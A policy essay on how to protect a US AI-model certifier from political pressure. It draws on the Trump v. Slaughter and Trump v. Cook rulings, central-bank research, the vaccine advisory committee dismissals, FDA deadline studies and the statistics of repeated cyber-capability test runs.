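Congress could keep out unqualified political loyalists by requiring members to have ten years' experience in computer security, biosecurity or testing AI systems. But experts can be partisan too, and if the requirement is narrow, most of the people who meet it will have worked for the companies whose systems they would be judging.

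The members would vote on Heron, but the staff would run the escape tests. Federal law has required merit hiring for many government jobs since 1883, and later laws let most career employees appeal if they are fired. New political leaders therefore inherit staff who know how the tests were done and would notice if a result was changed before it reached the members. This protection weakened in early 2026, when the Trump administration finalized a rule that lets it move tens of thousands of employees in policy-related jobs into a category without the usual appeal rights.

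Funding a certifier with fees stops politicians from withholding its money in the annual budget. If the five developers that already give the Commerce Department early access each paid $20 million a year, the certifier would have $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's budget. The fee should be a compulsory yearly levy, because a certifier paid per application would have a reason to keep applicants happy. Fees can give industry influence in other ways. Drug companies have paid the FDA fees since 1992, and the agency negotiates the terms with them before Congress renews the arrangement every five years.

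Secure funding also depends on a leader who wants the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of from annual appropriations, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who was also Trump's budget chief, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment. Congress later cut the maximum the bureau may draw by almost half.

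### What central banks show about protection on paper

Economists have studied protections like these more closely at central banks than anywhere else. A government facing an election is tempted to push interest rates down for a quick boom and deal with the inflation later. Many countries have therefore let a central bank set interest rates and made it hard for ministers to dismiss the bank's governor.

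In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central-bank laws of up to 72 countries on 16 features, such as the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal and the limits on lending to the government. They also counted how often each country changed its governor. Industrial countries with more protective laws had lower inflation. Among developing countries the laws made no clear difference, but countries that changed governors frequently tended to have high inflation. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by custom he offered to resign when the government or the finance minister changed, and the country went through almost one governor a year.

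Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found the same pattern among 16 industrial countries in 1993, and no sign that independence slowed growth. But these are correlations. Adam Posen argued that countries with a powerful financial industry that opposes inflation get both low inflation and an independent bank, so a law granting independence may do little by itself. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that legal independence explained little once they allowed for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade and past inflation.

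A government may sack a central bank governor for letting prices rise. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan studied governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that high inflation and political instability each made a governor more likely to lose the job. Some of the link between turnover and inflation therefore exists because inflation causes turnover.

In 2008, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and two colleagues offered an explanation for the mixed results. They found that reforms granting central banks independence reduced inflation most in countries where politicians faced moderate limits on their power. Politicians under weak limits could get round the new law, while those under strong limits had probably been following reasonable policies already.

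The safest way to judge how well an AI certifier is protected is to count departures as well as read its statute. CAISI looks fragile by that measure, since it still had no permanent head in November. The comparison with central banks is limited, because anyone can check the inflation rate every month, but the public would have no similar figure showing that political pressure had made a certifier too lenient.

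### Trump v. Slaughter

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) began with two dismissals at the FTC, which enforces consumer and competition law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and a 1914 statute let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not allege any of the three statutory grounds. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Court upheld that same protection for FTC commissioners.

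The Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled what was left of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution vests the executive power in one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone and must therefore be able to remove the officials who do it for him. He found support in a 1789 debate, in which the First Congress accepted that the president could dismiss department heads. The 1935 Court had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, but Roberts rejected those categories. An agency that carries out a law against private parties is using executive power, he wrote, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". He did not find the case close, because the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

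Roberts also questioned whether insulation works. He argued that an agency free of the president's control becomes more dependent on Congress, and he quoted a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, now a justice on the other side of the case, made the same point. He added that if the president controls the agency, voters know whom to blame and can remove him.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had built agencies on this model since 1887. Her most useful point for a designer is that the protections depend on one another. A president who can dismiss members at will can satisfy a party-balance rule on paper by firing every member of the other party, and can end a seven-year term at any time. Her example was the FTC. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026),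 many commissions designed for members of both parties now have only one or two members, all from the same party.

Voters who know that the president controls an agency may judge its findings by what they think of him. The Court's ruling on who may control an agency doesn't settle whether citizens will believe its findings.

The ruling probably applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the closest American model for a certifier that can block a dangerous product. Sotomayor lists it among the agencies likely to come under the president's control, and Trump had already dismissed one of its Democratic members in June 2025.

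### Trump v. Cook and the Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court protected one agency, the Federal Reserve. In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage documents. No president before him had tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued.

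Roberts again wrote for the majority. Cook had a fixed term that the president could end only for cause, so long-standing law required him to explain the evidence to her, give her a way to answer it and set a deadline for her answer. The president had done none of this properly. Roberts also held that courts may review the president's reasons. "Cause" here must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Otherwise any mistake could serve as a pretext, and governors would know that when they voted. The Court did not decide whether the allegation against Cook was true or whether it would be enough for removal.

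Trump's lawyers had not asked the Court to strike down the Federal Reserve's protection, but Roberts upheld it anyway because he saw the Fed as continuing the tradition of the early national banks. The First Congress chartered one in 1791 and left it largely to directors who answered to private shareholders, because its founders feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin its credit. A second bank followed in 1816.

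The exception drew criticism from both directions. Sotomayor asked why monetary policy alone should escape the new rule. Justice Clarence Thomas would have applied the rule to the Federal Reserve, if the Court reached the issue at all. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far and suggests that courts may look for similar founding-era precedents when other officials claim protection.

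An AI certifier would struggle to find a historical precedent for independence from the president. Perhaps the best candidate is an 1838 law under which federal judges appointed inspectors to examine the boilers and hulls of steamboats, which often exploded. Those inspectors did certify safety, but the law came 47 years after the First Bank, and many more inspectors have worked under the president's control.

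Congress also could not simply put the certifier inside the Federal Reserve. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* points to a passage in *Cook* that bars Congress from giving the bank new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Deciding whether Heron can help to make a pathogen has almost nothing to do with monetary policy.

### What a new federal certifier could still have

Congress can make it harder for a president to control a certifier, even if it can't stop him from dismissing the members. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several ways. Senate confirmation lets senators refuse a president's replacements. A quorum rule can stop a commission from acting when too few members remain, and a supermajority rule can require a vote from the minority party. Congress can also set procedures that an agency must follow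 before making a decision.

Suppose four of the five commissioners had to agree before Heron could go on sale. If the president fired the two from the other party, the remaining three could not approve it, and he would need the Senate to confirm at least one replacement. This would hinder a president who wants a model released, but not one who wants to keep a company's model off the market, because a commission with fewer than four members can't approve any company's model. And if the law let a model go ahead whenever the certifier failed to act, as the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would, a president could get models approved by firing commissioners. The Congressional Research Service also warns that rules like these can leave an agency slow or unable to act.

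A more promising approach is to separate testing a model from deciding whether to block it. In *Slaughter* the Court left room for federal bodies that use no executive power, and cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress could create a testing institute whose director the president may remove only for cause. The institute would examine Heron, compare the results with the statutory limits and publish its finding. The Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss, would then decide whether to block the model. Anthropic's draft already leaves that decision to a federal judge, who could use the institute's report as the main evidence.

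The president could still get his way on Heron, but he could not arrange for a different finding, so he would have to overrule a public one. That matters a good deal because a visible conflict between the institute and the Secretary gives journalists and opponents something specific to ask about.

The legal basis for protecting the institute's members is less secure than it appears. If the institute could force a developer to hand over Heron, a court might say it was enforcing the law against a private party. Congress could reduce that risk by having the Commerce Department demand the access and the institute only run the tests. The more legal effect the institute's finding had, the weaker the argument would be for protecting the people who made it. *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, decided by the Supreme Court in June 2025, concerned a panel of medical experts whose recommendations determine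 which preventive services most insurers must cover free. The statute called the panel independent, but six justices held that the health secretary could dismiss its members at will and review their recommendations, and that this control made their appointment constitutional.

Congress might also be able to protect officials below the top from removal, though this is uncertain. The Supreme Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of "inferior officers", who work under a superior whom the president appoints. CAISSI's director might qualify if the Commerce Secretary appointed him. *Slaughter* did not overrule those cases, but the law firm Paul Weiss lists inferior officers and the civil service among the questions the ruling leaves open. At the hearing, the government also accepted that the logic of its position extended to inferior officers.

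| Protection | Federal body that can block a model | Federal body that only tests and reports | State agency | Private evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | Allowed, but the president can cut them short | Stronger if for-cause protection survives | Yes | Under its own rules |
| Party balance | Allowed, but easy to evade | Allowed | Yes | Rarely relevant |
| For-cause removal protection | Almost certainly not | Possible, but untested | Depends on the state's constitution | Under its own rules |
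| Required expertise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through licensing criteria |
| Protected career staff | Yes, but weaker since 2026 | Yes, but weaker since 2026 | Under state law | Through employment contracts |
| Funding by fees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, ideally from a common pool |

Congress should also decide what happens if a court strikes down one of these protections. Courts usually remove the invalid clause and leave the rest of the statute in force. Legislators who had agreed to a powerful certifier only because it was independent would then have given its powers to the president. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the same concern about existing agencies in his separate opinion in *Slaughter*, and noted that Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto to take such powers back. A fallback clause could move the power to block models from the certifier to a judge if the certifier's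 members lost their protection.

### What states and private bodies can do

*Slaughter* interprets the part of the US Constitution that creates the presidency, so it does not govern state officials. California could give the members of an AI commission fixed terms and protection from removal without cause if its own constitution allowed it. So far, however, its legislators have replaced the commission in SB 813 with an agency under the governor.

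A private evaluator can protect its staff however it likes, and the president cannot fire them, but it must be careful about who appoints its board. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, is legally a non-profit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board as part of the government and struck down the extra protection from removal that Congress had given its members. If a state or federal agency chose a private evaluator's directors, the evaluator might lose the independence that was the reason for using a private body.

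### The vaccine committee loses its members

The most damaging recent evidence against delegated certification comes from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the expert committee behind that approach's best-known success. The CDC recommended the hepatitis B vaccine on ACIP's advice, and many state school rules refer to the committee's schedule. Its members were outside specialists who served overlapping four-year terms under conflict-of-interest rules, but the health secretary appointed them and they had no protection from removal.

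In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee. He argued that the committee had lost the public's trust because of its members' ties to industry. He also pointed out that the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. Staggered terms are meant to cause that kind of delay, and he gave it as a reason to end the members' terms early.

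In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn and to leave the decision to the family and doctor if the mother had tested negative for the virus. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children, without a committee vote. Kennedy needed no new law for any of this. Delegating the decision had once avoided a fight over the hepatitis B vaccine in every legislature, but it also let one official change the advice for the whole country.

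### The case in court

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts, Brian Murphy, suspended the January cuts, the appointments of 13 of the new members and the votes the committee had taken under Kennedy. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees like this one to be balanced. According to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026), Murphy concluded that Kennedy had instead chosen people "distinctly unqualified" to advise on vaccines.

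The balance rule dates from 1972 and covers both the points of view on a committee and the work it has to do. Expertise falls under the second part, because a committee that evaluates vaccines needs members who can do so. The rule does not protect anyone's job, and the order did not reinstate the 17 dismissed experts. A secretary who had replaced them with well-qualified people who shared his views would have been much harder to challenge.

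Other statutes gave the committee more legal weight than an ordinary advisory panel. Since 1993 its votes have determined which vaccines the federal government buys for the roughly half of American children who qualify for free ones. Since 2010 most private insurers have had to cover the vaccines it recommends without charge. Because Congress had tied money to the committee's decisions, Kennedy could hardly treat it as one source of advice among many. The medical groups argued that the CDC could not bypass the committee when the agency cut the vaccine schedule in January.

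The government also has a serious case. Malone and Malone argue in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that administrations of both parties replace scientific advisers. Robert Malone was one of Kennedy's appointees, so he is defending his own seat, but their main example is fair. In 2021 President Biden's environment chief removed the members of two scientific committees and appointed new ones, and a court rejected a claim that the new committees lacked balance. The Malones also doubt that a private association of doctors has suffered an injury that entitles it to sue over a government panel's membership. The doctors answered that their representatives had worked with the committee as official liaisons, according to *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers* in The Defender, which is published by an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to lead.

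The government appealed only the order against the 13 appointees, not the parts of the ruling that had suspended the committee's votes and the January cuts. On 6 October it told the appeals court that the committee could not meet because any new appointments might also be challenged in court. In June, the medical groups had blamed the health department itself for months of delay, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*.

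The judges seemed uneasy about how Murphy framed his order. Muyskens (2026), in *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*, reports that one judge could not tell what authority the order rested on. Chief Judge David Barron said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address." The judges did not rule that day. A decision against Murphy on this point would let Kennedy's appointees return but would not by itself revive the votes or the cuts that the government chose not to defend on appeal.

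By the time of the hearing, the committee had not met since December 2025 and had cancelled two meetings, so it could not issue recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines. A court could stop Kennedy's committee from acting but could not replace it with a competent one. The lawsuit also failed to take the dispute out of politics. The Cyprus Mail report identifies Murphy as a Democratic president's appointee, as American coverage of such rulings usually does, and a reader who distrusts Democrats can discount his order on those grounds.

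An AI certifier would face the same two dangers. If its findings were only advice, an administration could ignore them, as the CDC did with the committee in January. If they were binding, *Braidwood* and *Slaughter* suggest that the president or his appointees must be able to dismiss the people who make them. A rule requiring balance and expertise among the members helps with both dangers, because a court can enforce it without limiting the president's power to dismiss anyone. The statute should define the expertise precisely, specify who may sue to enforce the rule, and set out what the court should do with the seats while a case is pending. The judges' questions in October were about missing provisions of this kind.

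### Rival vaccine advice

States and medical societies began building substitutes before any court had acted. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii, all with Democratic governors, formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine recommendations, and a group of northeastern states set up a similar partnership. California also changed its law so that its rules no longer depended on the federal committee's later decisions. That month Florida's surgeon general, who serves a Republican governor, announced that he wanted to end all school vaccine requirements.

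In January 2026 the American Academy of Pediatrics published a childhood schedule that kept the hepatitis B dose at birth. The main association of health insurers had already promised that its members would keep covering every vaccine on the old schedule until the end of 2026. Parents who trusted their paediatrician therefore still had expert advice to follow. The expertise survived outside the government because the government's committee had never been the only body that had it.

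These substitutes limited the damage but made the division more visible. The official vaccine advice a family received now depended partly on which party governed its state, which is close to the outcome delegation was supposed to prevent.

AI certification would be harder to divide by state than vaccine policy. A state can write its own vaccine schedule, but Heron would reach users in every state on the day of its release, and a strict verdict in California would bind only developers that California could regulate. Independent evaluators would still be useful as a backup. If the federal government replaced its testers with loyalists, a private body such as METR, or Britain's AI Security Institute, could publish its own results, provided it already had staff and access to the models. This gives Congress a good reason to let several qualified bodies test each frontier model while the federal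 testers are still working normally.

### Trust follows control

KFF, a health research organisation, has tracked how many people trust the CDC for information about vaccines. In 2023, under President Biden, 88% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans did. Republican trust reached 51% after Trump and Kennedy took over, but by January 2026 it had fallen to 43%, and Democratic trust had fallen to 55%.

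The timing fits the change of party control, as it did in Pew's surveys on trust in the government to regulate AI. It also fits a reaction to what the new leaders did, and KFF's figures cannot separate the two. Democrats who noticed that Kennedy had dismissed the experts had good reason to lose confidence in the advice, whatever they thought of his party. Kennedy was right that the old committee had a problem with public trust, since six in ten Republicans did not trust the agency it advised. After he tried to fix this by dismissing the experts, trust in the CDC fell 33 points among Democrats and rose only 3 points among Republicans.

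The partisan gap in trust shrank from 48 points to 12, but average trust also fell, from 64% to 49% if the two parties count equally. Someone who looked only at the gap would have missed this decline. The gap could be zero because both parties distrusted Heron's certifier equally.

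## Running each approval: criteria, deadlines, timing and appeals

A president who cannot dismiss Heron's evaluators can still influence their verdict if someone can set the pass mark after seeing the score or choose when to announce the result. A fixed procedure removes some of that discretion. The certifier would publish its standard, fix its tests, run them, report the findings and any dissent, and decide by a set date. The developer could then appeal, and the certifier would keep checking the model after release.

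### Publishing the standard before the tests

If officials write the standard after Heron's results come in, they can choose whether Heron passes. In 2020 the FDA avoided most of this problem with the COVID-19 vaccines. On 30 June, four weeks before the large American trials began, it announced that a vaccine should cut cases by at least 50%, and that the lower end of the statistical interval around the estimate should be above 30%. The companies and everyone watching them knew what result the vaccines needed.

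The June guidance did not specify how long companies had to watch volunteers for side effects before seeking emergency authorization. In September the FDA proposed a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose, because serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. But the rule also made an authorization before the election on 3 November almost impossible. Trump said it sounded like "a political move", White House officials delayed it, and the FDA finally published it on 6 October in a briefing for its advisers. The accusation of political motives would have been much weaker if the rule had been in the June guidance.

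A new AI standard should apply only to models that developers submit after its publication. Officials will need an exception for newly discovered dangers, but they could abuse it. To discourage this, the statute could require them to describe the danger in writing and apply the new standard to every developer at the same time.

### How many runs settle a 50% limit

Britain's AI Security Institute has built a simulated corporate network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer version finished in 6 of 10, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

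Suppose the standard for Heron said that a model may complete this attack in no more than 50% of attempts. By that rule the April version seems to pass and the May version to fail, but ten attempts are too few to tell. The usual way to show the uncertainty is an exact 95% interval. If a model succeeds k times in n attempts, the interval runs from a low rate, p₁, to a high rate, p₂, which satisfy

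P(k or more successes, if the true rate is p₁) = 0.025 and P(k or fewer successes, if the true rate is p₂) = 0.025.

The limit is settled only if the whole interval lies on one side of 50%. The first two rows below are the institute's results, and the others show what would happen if the same success rates continued over more runs.

| Successes | Success rate | Exact 95% interval | Against a limit of 50% |
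|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% | Undecided |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% | Undecided |
| 9 of 30 | 30% | 15% to 49% | Below |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 49.7% to 69.7% | Undecided |
| 66 of 110 | 60% | 50.2% to 69% | Above |

So 30 runs would be enough to pass the April version and 110 to fail the May version, if luck did not push either score towards the limit. To have about an 80% chance of a clear answer, evaluators would need roughly 50 runs for a model whose true rate is 30% and 200 for one whose true rate is 60%. If the true rate is exactly 50%, testing may never produce a clear answer.

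The standard must therefore also specify whether a model passes when the interval includes the limit. After ten runs, both versions of Mythos Preview fail if the developer has to show that the rate is below 50%, and both pass if the certifier has to show that it is above 50%. Officials who could choose who bears the burden of proof for each model could reach either verdict from the same data.

The number of runs gives them a similar opportunity. Suppose the certifier ignores intervals and passes any model that succeeds in five or fewer of ten runs. A model with a true rate of 60% has a 37% chance of passing. If an official who favours the developer can order three batches of ten and count only the best, the chance rises to

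1 − (1 − 0.367)³ ≈ 0.75.

An official with a grudge can do the reverse and keep ordering batches until the model fails one. A model with a true rate of 40% has a 17% chance of failing one batch, but a 42% chance of failing at least one of three. Neither official has to falsify anything, and asking for another batch "to be sure" sounds responsible. If the certifier commits to 200 runs in advance, extra batches obviously depart from the plan.

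Other test settings also affect the result. The institute let the models use up to 100 million tokens (units of text) per attempt and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. The institute's network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier to attack than a well-run company's. Someone who wanted Heron to pass could ask for a lower token limit or a defended network, and someone who wanted it to fail could ask for a higher limit or an undefended network. Each request has respectable technical grounds, so the certifier should choose the settings before it receives a model.

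Fixed settings also make unequal treatment easier to notice. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as the April version of Anthropic's model had. A certifier that passed one of them and ordered more runs for the other would have to explain why.

### Findings and dissent

In their report on Heron, the evaluators should give the number of runs, the successes, the settings and the interval before they discuss release. Officials who dislike a result may be unable to change the number but could still soften the summary. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that CAISSI's findings might be "altered or muted" to please the industry. A simple safeguard is to have the testers sign their own report and to have anyone above them who disagrees attach a signed note instead of editing the text.

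An official can overrule reviewers in public, as happened at the FDA in 2016. The agency approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, although its reviewers thought the evidence was too weak. It then released the memos in which they argued with Janet Woodcock, the official who made the decision. Many scientists thought she was wrong, but they could see from the memos who had decided and why.

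Evaluators who disagree with the majority should be able to record their disagreement too. On 10 December 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted 17–4, with one abstention, in favour of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine at a meeting that anyone could watch online. Some of the dissenters objected mainly to including 16- and 17-year-olds, for whom there was little data. Their reasons showed that the disagreement was not only about whether the vaccine worked.

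Recording dissent can reduce public support for a decision. Gollust and colleagues found that people who read that politicians and doctors disagreed about requiring the HPV vaccine were less willing to support the requirement. But the news brief they read gave no reasons for the disagreement, and a narrow objection may do less damage than a vague report of disagreement. Suppressed dissent also tends to become public anyway, through politicians who find it useful. A dissenter on Heron could be asked to name the finding she rejects and the test result that would change her mind.

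### What deadlines do to reviewers

A certifier with no deadline can block a model by delaying its decision indefinitely. Deadlines prevent that but may make reviewers careless. The best evidence on their effects comes from drug approval. Since 1992 the FDA has promised to decide on most new drugs within a set time in return for fees from the companies. By 2008 the promise covered 90% of applications, and the limit was ten months for ordinary drugs and six for important ones. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

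Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, then studied whether approval deadlines made drugs less safe. He examined approval times going back to 1950 with Evan James Zucker, a medical student, and Jerry Avorn, a professor of medicine, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes. They reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later.

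The FDA said it could not reproduce the result. One of its officials argued that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, the strongest kind of label warning, but said the FDA's records had missed many as well. In his corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of 226 others.

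Those percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so a dispute over a few warnings matters a great deal. The two sides also seem to have classified approvals differently, because 88 drugs are only 28% of the total, far from a vast majority.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) re-examined the question with more years of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Once the six-month deadline applied, an important drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly 12 times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadline was introduced. Among 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that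 reviewers who are short of time neglect the final stage of review, when they settle the label and the risk management plan.

The safety result is still in dispute. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the 2012 analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. With cleaned data, they found the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant." Nardinelli was an FDA economist defending his agency's record, but the objection is reasonable. Reviewers may spend all the available time on the drugs with the most worrying data, and those drugs would have more safety problems later even if reviewers had not hurried. Deadlines clearly change when reviewers decide, but it is less certain that they make the decisions worse.

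### A 30-day review with release by default

The American AI Security Act would put the NSA under more deadline pressure than the FDA faces. When the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market and the agency risks losing fees, but a model could go on sale if the NSA missed its deadline. The NSA would also have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, while the FDA has six or ten months. MeriTalk reports that in that time the NSA would have to study the model, information about its training and safety tests, and the developer's deployment plans.

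If one attempt at the simulated network attack took 12 hours and the NSA could run ten at once, 200 attempts would take ten days. This one test of one danger would use a third of the basic review period.

If Heron is released by default when officials miss the deadline, an administration that dislikes its developer cannot hold it back by not answering. But officials who like the developer could give the evaluators too little computing power to finish in time, and Heron would then be released without anyone signing an approval.

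A better rule would require the certifier to publish a list of its finished and unfinished tests on day 30. A judge, or an official named in the statute, would then have five days to allow Heron's release or grant one extension for specific tests. The 30 days should start only when the developer has supplied everything the tests need. Otherwise, the developer could use up the time by supplying it late.

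### A verdict before an election

The COVID-19 vaccines also show how much the date of an approval can matter. In September 2020 many Americans suspected that Trump would push a vaccine through before the election. On 8 September the heads of nine drug companies pledged not to seek approval until a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. After that, a president who wanted an early approval would have needed a company willing to publicly break its pledge.

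During the same two weeks, researchers were measuring the damage that an early approval might do. They asked 5,014 American adults to imagine that the FDA had approved a vaccine on a particular date, which they varied at random. The University of Washington's summary of the research, *Timing of COVID-19 Vaccine Approval and Endorsement by Public Figures* (2021), reports that approval a week before the election rather than a week after reduced stated intention to get vaccinated by 14%. The vaccine was the same, so suspicion of politics must have made the difference. Bokemper, Huber and colleagues' *Timing of COVID-19 vaccine approval and endorsement by public figures* (2021) also found that politicians' endorsements divided the people who were most confident in vaccines. Support from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised confidence more broadly, though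 one of the researchers said in Medical Xpress' *Politics affect public buy-in on COVID-19 vaccine, study shows* (2020) that Democrats were more willing than Republicans to follow his advice.

An experiment in October 2020, reported in *Endorsements vs. information*, produced a similar result. An endorsement by Trump lowered intentions to get vaccinated by about 9 points and widened the gap between the parties, while one by Fauci raised intentions by 5.5 points in both parties. When people saw both endorsements, Fauci's cancelled the harm done by Trump's.

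Waiting until after the election did not end the political conflict. Pfizer had planned an early look at its data after 32 cases of Covid-19, which might have come in October, but dropped it after talking to the FDA. On 9 November, six days after the vote, the company announced that its vaccine was effective, and Trump accused the agency and the Democrats of having kept the news from voters. On 11 December the White House chief of staff reportedly told the head of the FDA to authorize the vaccine that day or resign. The FDA head disputed that account, and the agency authorized the vaccine that evening.

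*The role of non–COVID-specific and COVID-specific factors in predicting a shift*, which followed people in five states, found that intentions to get vaccinated were lowest in September and October 2020 and then recovered. The election was only one of the changes that followed, as the trials also reported excellent results. But by the spring of 2021, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to want the vaccine, even though the FDA had kept to its published criteria. A careful approval can avoid one cause of partisan division without preventing others.

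The safest arrangement for Heron is for nobody to choose the decision date. The certifier would announce the date when it accepted the application, and keep to it. A developer could still time its application so that the decision came just before an election, so the certifier could refuse to start any review due to end in the four weeks before a federal vote. That would delay some models by about a month every two years. The rule should not apply to warnings about models already on sale, because people need to know about a real danger even if an election is near.

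The certifier should also be wary of provisional certificates. In *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, a 2020 survey, people were more hesitant about a vaccine that had only an emergency authorization. When Pfizer's vaccine moved from emergency to full approval in August 2021, the change did not sway unvaccinated Americans, according to the University of Utah's *How FDA approval affected vaccine uptake* (2022). This is weak evidence about everyone else, because people who were still unvaccinated by then were hard to persuade, but it suggests that full certification later might not win back the trust a certifier lost by releasing Heron early under a lower standard.

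### Appeals

When Anthropic lost Fable 5, it could appeal only to the government. A developer whose model fails should be able to appeal to a small panel of experts, drawn by lot from a list that the certifier published before the application. The panel would check whether the certifier had followed its test plan, calculated correctly and applied the published limit, but not whether the limit was too strict, since that is for Congress to decide. A federal court could then check whether everyone had obeyed the statute.

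Retesting on appeal brings back the problem of repeated batches. If Heron's true success rate were 60% and it could run a second batch of ten after failing the first, its chance of passing would rise from 37% to 60%. The panel should add the new runs to the old ones instead of replacing them.

Developers will appeal refusals, but nobody has a comparable motive to appeal a lenient approval. An official who wants to avoid conflict, or whose party is close to the developer, will notice that only refusals lead to litigation. The law could let state attorneys general challenge approvals, but most are elected partisans who would be tempted to use this power against the other party's certifier. It would be safer to let a fixed number of the certifier's own evaluators refer an approval to the same panel.

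### Review after release

A certificate for Heron 1.0 should lapse when the developer changes the model substantially. The AI Security Institute points out that large jumps in capability don't always come with a new release, and the newer of the two versions of Mythos Preview was probably stronger than the earlier one. It completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. Their results on the first network are weaker evidence, because with only ten runs each, two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

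Officials can choose which models to review again, so an administration could keep reopening the file of a company it disliked and never review an ally's. The statute can limit this discretion by listing the events that trigger a review, such as a working bypass of a model's safeguards, and by requiring the certifier to select a few other models at random each year.

Legal powers alone may not make reviews faster. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more authority over drugs already on sale. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues examined whether the agency acted sooner as a result. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that across 560 drugs the overall time to the first safety action did not change significantly, although some kinds of action came earlier.

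### Why a separate body should investigate accidents

If Heron helped someone attack a hospital, the certifier would have to ask whether approving the model had been a mistake. Its officials would have a strong incentive to blame the hospital or the developer instead, and so would a president who had praised the approval.

The United States dealt with this conflict in aviation by separating the two jobs. The FAA certifies aircraft, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. In 1972 a badly latched cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, but the pilots were able to land. The NTSB recommended changes to the door, but the head of the FAA accepted an informal promise from the manufacturer instead of ordering them. Two years later the same fault brought down a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris and killed 346 people. The NTSB was then part of the Transportation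 Department, which also contains the FAA. Later in 1974 Congress made the NTSB fully independent, on the grounds that investigators may have to criticise the department's agencies.

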